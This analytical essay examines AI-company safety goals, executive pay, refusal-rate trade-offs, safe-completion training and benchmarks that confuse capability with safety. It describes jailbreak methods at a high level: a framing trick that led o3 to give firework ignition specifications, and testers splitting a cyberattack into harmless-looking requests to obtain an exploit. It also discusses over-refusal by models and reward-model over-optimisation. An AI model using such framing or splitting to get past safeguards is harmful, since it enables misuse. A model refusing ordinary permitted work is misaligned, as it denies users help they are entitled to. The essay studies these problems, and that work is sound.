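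Locke and Latham's evidence is much stronger than their critics', but it mainly shows that goals raise performance on the task they target. Most of the studies measured little else, so they don't settle the dispute. In the 40-hour example, a researcher who recorded only the measured task would see time spent on it double from 20 hours to 40 and conclude that the bonus worked. The critics' cases show real damage outside the goal, but provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

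Locke and Latham found that a difficult performance goal can backfire when a task is complex and unfamiliar, and that people often do better with a goal to learn something. This may be their most important finding for safety work. "Find five new ways in which the model fails" is a learning goal, and "get the rate below 2%" is a performance goal. The performance goal suits a team that already knows how to reduce the rate, but a team that doesn't yet know what is wrong would probably do better with the learning goal.

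Deadlines have caused a mild version of the problem at Anthropic. Its first safety policy required it to repeat certain evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round three days late, after using the extra time to improve elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. It also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, so a round could be on schedule and still be weak. The longer interval also leaves more time for a model to gain a dangerous ability between tests.

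### Safety in executive pay

Microsoft provides the clearest documented link between pay and something like safety at a large AI company. For the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, it changed the operational part of its executives' cash bonuses to emphasise its Secure Future Initiative, a multiyear programme to improve cybersecurity across all its products. Cybersecurity is not a measure of how safely AI models behave.

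Only a small part of Microsoft executives' pay depends on security. Fintool's *Judson Althoff* profiles one of the five executives whose pay the company discloses. Half of Althoff's cash bonus depended on revenue and operating income, and the other half on an assessment in three categories: security; products, customers and stakeholders; and culture. If the three count equally, security determines a sixth of the bonus, or about $414,000 of his $2.48 million target. Shares make up an average of about 82% of target pay for the five executives other than the chief executive, so a sixth of the cash bonus is less than 3% of the total.

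The board also judges operational performance instead of calculating it. Althoff received 156.67% of target on the operational half and 117% on the financial half, while Satya Nadella, the chief executive, received 151.67% on the operational part. A shareholder can't tell from these figures how well either did on security. In the multitask model, using judgement has the advantage that the board can reward work no formula captures, but the board can also be generous. Business results affect pay more visibly. Nadella's total fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*, attributes to weaker Xbox revenue.

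There is no known safety criterion for pay at Anthropic. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) describes the terms in the company's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing. The new stock units for Dario and Daniela Amodei depend on the listing and on their staying at the company, and neither Gerut nor Stanciuc mentions a safety condition. This is weak evidence about the company as a whole, because a news summary could easily omit a minor condition and the filing's pay tables cover only two of the seven founders.

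SpaceX, which also has an AI business, gave Elon Musk two very large share awards before going public in June 2026. Both depend on the company's market value. Gerut reports that one also requires a human colony on Mars and the other requires data centres in space, but reports no safety condition for Musk. By contrast, some drilling and oil companies include accident rates in their bonus formulas.

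Shares are an incentive even when no target is attached. Each Anthropic founder's stake could be worth between $21 billion and $30 billion, depending on what investors expect the company to earn. Safety work raises that value only to the extent that investors notice and care about it. The founders have pledged 80% of their stock to charity, which weakens the personal motive, though the pledges aren't legally binding. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, which offers some staff base salaries above $400,000, worries about how sudden wealth will affect employees' commitment to its mission. Funding can also depend on commercial results, since Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to IPO documents described by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

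Anthropic's main structural response to these incentives is to give trustees a role in choosing its board. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees who are intended to have no financial interest in the company generally elect a majority of the board. This resembles the fixed salary in the multitask model because it removes a reason to favour measurable commercial work without giving anyone a specific reason to do safety work. The trustees also don't set the daily priorities of engineers who own stock.

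### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic publishes more about its safety goals than about its pay. In February 2026 it introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, preventing misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic (2026) hopes the list will be a "forcing function", a commitment that makes departments with different managers coordinate and prioritize the work. It also hopes other developers will copy the practice. All full-time employees, the board and the trustees can read an unredacted version.

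The goals are easier to assess when sorted by what counts as success. An activity goal requires the company to do some work, an output goal requires it to deliver something, and an outcome goal requires a result, such as a safeguard that stops more attacks.

| Goal | Due | Type | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Activity | Met |
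| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Output | Met, no new goal |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | Output | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model wrote an output | 30 September 2026 | Output | "Broadly achieved" |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Output | Met |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Mostly activity | Retired |
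| Match outside testers at breaking safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Outcome, on a test | Met early |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Output | Open |
| Monitor internal AI development centrally | 1 January 2027 | Output | Open |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Output | Open |
| Publish two further policy proposals | 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027 | Output | Open |

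Matching outside testers was the only goal that Anthropic could have missed after doing all the planned work. This is understandable, since a company controls whether it finishes a report but has much less control over whether attackers succeed. But many of the outputs affect safety only indirectly. The January policy goal is to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to make one, so Anthropic is unlikely to miss it unless it publishes neither.

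### Two revised goals

The data-retention goal concerned how long Anthropic keeps customers' conversations. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps nothing, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old versions, records the original promise to complete an internal analysis by 1 April and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". The detailed terms were looser. Within six weeks of the report, Anthropic would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one.

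Staff finished the report on 29 March. On 5 May Anthropic announced that it would not set a new goal. It said it had started a major project to improve retention for certain future models, and that "other internal processes" would keep the project moving without a public deadline. This may well be true, and the report was useful if it led to a major project. However, outsiders can't see the report or the internal processes, so they know only that Anthropic delivered a document. The explanation also fits poorly with the Roadmap's stated purpose, because if internal processes are enough for a large project involving customers, security and misuse, it isn't obvious which projects need a public goal.

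On the same day, Anthropic postponed a research goal that was due in ten days. The project would explore how the company could work under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase, an inventory of components with rough costs and timelines, from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had moved the resources to its broader list of security improvements, where it expected them to do more good. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

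Anthropic had said it would try not to weaken goals merely because "we simply can't execute". Judging by the company's account, this postponement seems to have been a change of priorities rather than a failure to execute. A sensible manager would move people from a speculative project to more valuable work, and a rigid deadline would have discouraged that. But a team that had fallen behind could give the same explanation. The work that took priority isn't due until July 2027, its published details are limited, and it will count as a success if only "a strong majority" of the improvements are completed.

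The later results partly support Anthropic's account. By October the company had completed the inventory, begun putting some of the controls into production, and built prototype environments to test how much they would reduce productivity. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, despite the doubts it had in May. It had largely left out the physical controls in favour of other work, which is perhaps why it said "broadly achieved".

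### The red-teaming and alignment goals

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In February it set a goal of developing an internal red-teaming method at least as good as all the bounty participants together, and said it was only moderately confident it would succeed.

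The resulting automated system competed with people to get past classifiers, the filters that block help with biological weapons, using eight questions against each of three generations of classifiers. According to Anthropic, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. The company says the work was completed on 6 October, almost three months early.

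This is the best evidence in the Roadmap's record of a real improvement. People paid to find jailbreaks set the standard the system had to meet, so Anthropic couldn't pass just by doing more work or writing a longer report. A system that finds weaknesses in two days also gives engineers more chances to fix them before a release.

The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic ran the bounty, built the system and judged the result. It plans to publish more detail, and an important question is whether the system had seen the human submissions before it made its own attempts. The system's speed doesn't show how quickly the company fixes what it finds. The result also doesn't show that the goal worked as a forcing function, because Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind when it set the goal and might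 have built the system on the same schedule without one.

Anthropic's alignment goal, due on 1 October, was partly about Claude's Constitution, the document in which the company describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic was to keep the public version current, check training data against it, and assess models' behaviour with several methods, including interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal instead of marking it complete. It had done most of the work, but had tested its own alignment arguments "not as extensively as we had intended".

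It had also stopped routinely using one of the checks it had promised. Staff had run this oversight process on a sample of training data and rewards, and it had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later run again flagged nothing. If the check was redundant, ending it freed people for better work, and continuing it only because it was on a public list would have been the sort of waste that critics of targets complain about.

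But a check may find nothing because it is bad at detecting problems. The archived goal describes a search for serious inconsistencies "in ways that Claude itself can detect", so a blind spot in Claude could affect both the training data and the inspection. Anthropic could test for this by planting known violations in a sample and counting how many the process catches. Without such a result, two runs that found nothing are only modest evidence that the data are clean.

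Anthropic's long-term aim for alignment was that serious violations of the Constitution in real use should be rare or require deliberate jailbreaks, but this aim never had a date or a number. The only alignment commitment on the Roadmap that still has a deadline is to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. In July, the company moved the start of the 90 days from the internal update to the deployment. Publishing a document on time is easy to verify, but it is a very small part of alignment. Anthropic says it is still considering which goals work best for alignment. A pause may be better than a poor target, since under the multitask model, it is often better to have no target for work that is hard to measure. However, outsiders have less to check in the meantime.

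### How much did the goals force?

Anthropic released the Roadmap alongside a rewrite of its safety policy that dropped an implied promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind. Critics therefore asked whether softer goals could serve the same purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In thezvi's view, the old capability thresholds had constrained the company, or at least would have forced it to admit when it broke a commitment, and the new policy did neither.

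The record since then supports part of this criticism. Anthropic changed its goals when it preferred other work, so they weren't binding. But it admitted the changes, and few companies make their revisions as easy to check. Its log gives a date and a reason for each change, and the archive keeps the original wording, so readers can see that chemical weapons are missing from the red-teaming result.

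Williams and Freund were more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They were rather negative at first but came to think that honest, revisable goals were better than promises the company wouldn't keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a perverse reason not to announce that a model had crossed a capability threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. Non-binding goals give the company less reason to hide bad news. Williams and Freund still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

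Goal-setting research finds that difficult goals change behaviour most, which is a reason to doubt that the easier goals had much effect. Anthropic was "highly confident" from the start that it would finish the data-retention report, so that goal probably did little more than set a finishing date. The red-teaming goal was harder and had a clearer test, so it is more likely to have changed what employees did. Proving that would require knowing what they would otherwise have worked on.

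Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. In the 40-hour example, reserving 20 hours for unmeasured work would keep the value at 20, even with a bonus on the rest. Timesheets wouldn't show whether the reserved hours were well spent. But a staffing minimum would protect work that has no score yet, and an auditor could check it without judging how safe the model is.

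## Refusal rates as targets

Most of the goals on Anthropic's Roadmap were for reports and prototypes, but a team that trains a chat model can work on a more definite number, such as the harmful-answer rate. A model can reach 0% by refusing everything. It would also pass xAI's threshold of fewer than one answer per 20 restricted queries, but its false-refusal rate would be 100%. A model that answers everything gets the opposite result, so neither rate means much without the other.

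### The price of preventing forty harmful answers

Suppose a company receives one million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 999,000 are legitimate. It can choose between two models.

| Model | Harmful-answer rate | False-refusal rate | Harmful answers | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| B | 1% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 |

Switching from A to B prevents 40 harmful answers and adds 39,960 wrong refusals, or 999 for each harmful answer prevented. About 98% of the requests that B refuses are legitimate. Each model's two error rates average 3%, so a company that used this average as its target would consider the models equally good.

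Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the harm done by answering one of them, and *R* the cost of one wrong refusal. If a change lowers the harmful-answer rate by Δ*h* and raises the false-refusal rate by Δ*f*, it does more good than harm when

*p* × Δ*h* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × Δ*f* × *R*

In the example both rates change by four percentage points, so *H* has to be more than 999 times *R*. If a wrong refusal makes someone spend two minutes rewording, 999 of them take up about 33 hours. That is a lot of time to lose to stop one scam email that the sender could have written anyway, but almost nothing if it stops someone from making a nerve agent. Some wrong refusals do much more harm than two lost minutes, for instance when a parent asks whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose of a medicine.

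The trade improves if the company can confine the extra refusals to topics where harmful requests are common. On a topic where 5% of requests are harmful, the same four-point exchange produces 19 wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented. This is the best argument for strict rules on a few dangerous subjects and relaxed ones elsewhere, although the wrong refusals then fall mostly on people who work in the dangerous subjects.

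Real trade-offs are hard to calculate because test results don't include the share of real requests that are harmful, which a company has to estimate from its traffic. Tests for false refusals also usually consist of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, and a model that refuses 5% of those will refuse a far smaller share of requests for recipes or spreadsheet formulas. A refusal also doesn't always prevent the harm, since the person may reword the request or try another model.

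### From too many refusals to advertising fewer

Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, became a well-known example of excessive refusal. That year Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. The researchers thought it was reacting to words like "kill" instead of the meaning of the request. Refusals fell considerably when they removed Meta's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Some of the excess caution therefore came from the system prompt, which Meta could change without retraining the model.

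XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, does the same on a larger scale, with 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful and a smaller set of truly harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too, which suggests that many developers had been trading one error for the other rather than reducing both. Part of OR-Bench consists of prompts that several leading models had already refused. That part is useful for comparing models but exaggerates how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

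Companies soon began to advertise fewer refusals. Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, wrongly refused about 35% of the XSTest prompts it was tested on, compared with 9% for Claude 3 Opus four months later. In April 2025 Meta said that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Refusing to discuss a political controversy rarely prevents a crime, so lowering that rate carries less risk. But a model can also lower it by giving slanted answers, so a refusal rate for political topics needs a separate measure of bias.

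Some companies continued to report only the harmful-answer rate. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives answer rates between 0.00 and 0.01 on thousands of queries that the model should refuse, including attempts to trick it, and a rate of 0.14 when the model worked as an agent. xAI wrote that reasoning about its policy made Grok 4 more precise, so that it refused only requests with a clear intent to do harm. This may be true, but xAI gave no false-refusal rate to support it, and a model that refused everything would have matched the chat results.

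### Refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives both rates for several models. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table below shows results for the API, which software developers use without Anthropic's system prompt, and for claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. The harmful-answer rates are 100% minus Anthropic's "harmless response rate".

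| Model | Harmful answers, API | False refusals, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai | False refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | – | – |

These figures are one version old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models on 9 November. They cannot be compared with the XSTest results because the prompts differ. Still, a false-refusal rate below 1% on sensitive topics would have been remarkable in 2023.

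On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 and gave harmful answers about as often, so it did better on this test. On the API, false refusals fell from 0.01% to zero, while harmful answers rose from 3.06% to 5.33%. A team whose only target was the false-refusal rate could report the API result as a success.

The system prompt has a much larger effect than the change of model. Adding it to Fable 5.1 cuts the rate of harmful answers by 4.86 percentage points and raises the rate of false refusals by 0.34 points. In the earlier example of a million requests, the prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and add about 3,400 wrong refusals, or 70 for each harmful answer prevented. The real number of wrong refusals is probably lower, because the legitimate prompts in the test are all on sensitive subjects.

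The old trade-off remains, however. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The next month it described Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. Companies now present low rates of over-refusal and harmful answers as achievements in the same paragraph, which gives staff a reason to care about both.

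### Blocks that the refusal rate leaves out

The rates in the table are for the model without the classifiers Anthropic uses in production, which can block requests the model itself would have answered. For cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, and acknowledged that the classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. When a classifier blocks a security engineer's benign work, that is in practice a false refusal, but the 0.34% doesn't include it.

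Refusal rates can miss many blocks. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block dual-use work such as virology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. Fable 5 had one of the lowest false-refusal rates in Anthropic's table, so a biologist who chose a model by that rate would have been badly misled.

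Anthropic also had to choose between fewer mistakes and more openness. According to a statement quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company first used some safeguards that users couldn't see, because it could target them more narrowly and they produced very few false positives. It then apologised and made them visible. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected more false positives until it improved the classifiers. The visible version would look worse on a false-refusal target, but it lets users report the mistakes they see.

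### Safe-completions

OpenAI tried to avoid the trade-off by changing what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a weakness of o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. o3 gave full electrical specifications for igniting a firework composition from a distance when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The training had focused on the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise, and neglected what the answer would let someone do.

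Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two reward models grade each reply. One gives a safety score *s* from 0, for a serious violation of OpenAI's content policy, to 1, for none. The other gives a helpfulness score *h* from 0 to 1. The reward is

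*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked. It can also earn one indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering something safe that serves the user's goals. For the firework question, full specifications might get *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.09. A one-line refusal might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. Advice about certified equipment and where to find the manufacturer's data could get *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, which earns 0.6 and easily wins. (These scores are invented.)

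Multiplying the scores can still rank a less safe reply higher. A borderline reply with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.7 would score 0.7, more than the safe advice. The result therefore depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

OpenAI changed its policy on crime accordingly. The old rule was to refuse requests that sought or resembled instructions for wrongdoing. The new one depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may give an overview of common car-theft methods but not targeted help. If a user states an intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even information it would otherwise provide.

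### Testing safe-completions

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, and differed only in the type of safety training. The models in the second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method.

The evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four replies per prompt from each model. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and graded the helpfulness of the safe replies from 1 to 4. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and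 by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious prompts.

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts could come at least partly from adding advice to refusals. The grading scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety education 2 points, and the training rewards the model for adding such material. A model that refuses just as often as before, but adds useful advice each time, gains a point. That advice can help the user, but the higher score doesn't mean that the model has found a way to help safely with the malicious request.

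As a more independent check, three to five human reviewers compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They did not know which model had produced each reply and had not seen OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Judged safe | More helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

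The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. This is good evidence that the method improved more than just its own automatic score, although OpenAI ran the study and the reviewers considered only one broad category of harm.

The harmful-answer rate also ignores severity. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies overall on these prompts, so its lower share wasn't just the result of making more minor mistakes. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor. A target that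 counts every failure equally would have penalised the company for replacing a few serious failures with a larger number of minor ones.

### A new proxy for helpfulness

Safe-completion training replaces one proxy with two that are harder to check. Recognising a refusal is easier than judging whether a reply serves the user's "underlying well-being and goals". The helpfulness model scores replies using only the prompt and the reply, without data on whether the user benefited. After enough training, a model might attach a list of plausible alternatives to every refusal because the helpfulness model gives such lists high scores, which would be an ordinary case of over-optimising a reward model.

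The false-refusal rate also becomes harder to interpret. GPT-5 responded to the firework question by declining to give any specifications, then offering a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed pyrotechnician who needed the numbers would probably call this a refusal, while a grader looking for complete refusals might not. If a company moves from bare refusals to replies of this kind, its measured refusal rate can fall more than users' frustration does. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a way of steering models towards constructive replies that changes what the model writes around a refusal but not which requests it refuses. That makes refusals easier to count, but the model keeps making the same mistakes about which requests to refuse.

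Tests that judge one answer at a time can also miss an attack spread across several requests. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, and in ten sessions they split a cyberattack into requests that looked defensive or educational. Anthropic's policy allowed each of those requests. In four of the sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit with help from a weaker model, which in three cases assembled it from the pieces. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results alone, so the extra danger may be small. But a test of single replies would have counted Fable 5.1's answers as correct, and refusing all the requests would have raised its false-refusal rate.

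### What counts as a failure

Two companies that report the same rate may be counting different things. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grader marks many such replies as harmful because of the procedural detail, even when they discourage drug use. A public health worker might prefer the same reply to a refusal. If Anthropic trained the model to lower the rate of replies marked harmful, the model could easily stop giving advice that protects people who are going to inject anyway.

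xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a clear example from biology. One test consists of difficult questions that are "non-malicious but could be used in biological uplift work", and xAI reports the share that the model refuses as a safeguard result. It rose from 83.3% for Grok 4.5 to 90.7% for Grok 4.6. To a researcher with a legitimate reason for asking, the same increase is a rise in false refusals. Given how severe a biological attack could be, refusing may well be the right policy, but that is a judgement about the relative costs of the two errors, and the refusal rate can't settle it.

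Grok 4.6 refused 0.0% of the benign requests in a set of cybersecurity tasks, but xAI gives no general false-refusal rate. On the same set, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful and dual-use requests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7%. xAI had decided that models should refuse all of those dual-use requests. OpenAI's safe-completion policy allows partial answers to some dual-use questions, so part of the gap may reflect a disagreement about how models should handle such requests.

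xAI's self-harm test shows how a company can write a better definition. The model fails if it assists with self-harm, but also if it refuses without directing the user to help, or if it doesn't recognise that a message implies a crisis. A model that refuses everything with one curt sentence would do perfectly on an ordinary harmful-answer rate and terribly on this test. A team working to lower xAI's number therefore has to teach the model to notice distress and respond to it, which is much closer to what a person in crisis needs.

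Grok 4.6 failed this self-harm test 0.84% of the time, up from 0.50% for Grok 4.5, while its harmful-answer rate on general requests fell from 1.10% to 0.93%. xAI labels the self-harm figure "compliance", although it includes refusals that are merely unhelpful. The increase could come from more dangerous answers or more unhelpful refusals. These need different fixes, but xAI doesn't report them separately.

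In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's measures for mental health and self-harm track only whether the model violated a policy, not whether the response helped the user. xAI's definition partly addresses this objection, but a model could still pass by adding a crisis-line number to an otherwise dismissive reply.

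## Training a model on what the evaluation measures

When training raises a model's safety score, it is often hard to tell whether the model has become safer, partly because many safety tests were doubtful measures of safety even before anyone trained on them.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is an evaluation that its developers publish so that others can use it to compare models. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for well-understood risks, usually with fixed prompts, and two tested for problems nobody had anticipated. Pass rates were the main or only result for 166. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and the developers of 14 gave a principled reason for their scale.

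Yu and colleagues suggest estimating how often a failure will occur in use by multiplying a model's harmful-answer rate in each category by that category's share of real requests. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, with harmful-answer rates from the AIR-Bench 2024 benchmark and request shares from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Category | Harmful-answer rate | Share of real requests | Harmful answers per million requests |
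|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

(The last column applies their formula. Their own published results for violence and sexual content don't follow from it and seem to be mistakes.)

The model answers a smaller share of the sexual test prompts than of the violent ones, but in real use it gives an estimated six times or so as many harmful answers about sex. A team trying to lower its average rate across the four categories would probably start with violence. The estimate is crude because it assumes that real requests in a category are as harmful as the test prompts, and most are probably milder. It also ignores severity, as does the harmful-answer rate.

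Tests with the same label may measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Two good tests of the same concept should rank models similarly, but for safety concepts the rankings often agreed only weakly. This doesn't prove that any one test is bad, since "bias" or "refusal" can reasonably cover several things.

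Desai and colleagues also found tests that seem to measure the wrong thing. Developers measure bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so the improvements in bias they report may be improvements in reasoning.

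### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how common this problem was. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of abilities such as mathematics and reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the tests that varies most between models. They used this component, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score.

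Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where higher scores mean safer behaviour. They compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low.

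| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 0.787 |
| BBQ, context gives the answer | Answers correctly | 0.768 |
| BBQ, context is ambiguous | Doesn't fall back on a stereotype | −0.373 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −0.314 |
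| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

The paper "Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. TruthfulQA was one of these, so a company could train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and still report progress on it. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable, so a company would have to work to reduce it.

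Sometimes the problem comes from the formula for the score. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and always claims to be certain, while model B is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. B is perfectly calibrated and A is overconfident. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. For a model with accuracy *a* that always states the same confidence *c*, it equals

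(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

A gets 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and B gets 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, so A gets the better (lower) score despite being overconfident. Only the first term measures calibration. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of only 0.201. The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes.

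The researchers summarised their results in a post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, and readers raised some good objections. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a high correlation between capability and safety scores might partly reflect real safety work. The result also depends on which models the researchers choose. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations weren't causal and might not persist, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as models improve. Another reader noted that a correlation doesn't show how much scores change. A benchmark on which the strongest models barely outscore the weakest is not much use for advertising, even if its scores correlate perfectly with capability.

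An improvement in a safety score can be real even if the score correlates highly with model capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But the high correlation weakens a company's claim that its safety work caused the improvement. It is also a reason not to make the score a safety team's target, since the score would probably have risen anyway. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, since one that gave out random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

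### Later tests of the same idea

More recent work supports the general concern but makes the individual correlations look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each is unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge and a general knowledge test was 0.71 when they weighted safe and unsafe records equally, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe records. It had been 0.85 for the first nine models, which supports some readers' concern about the choice of models.

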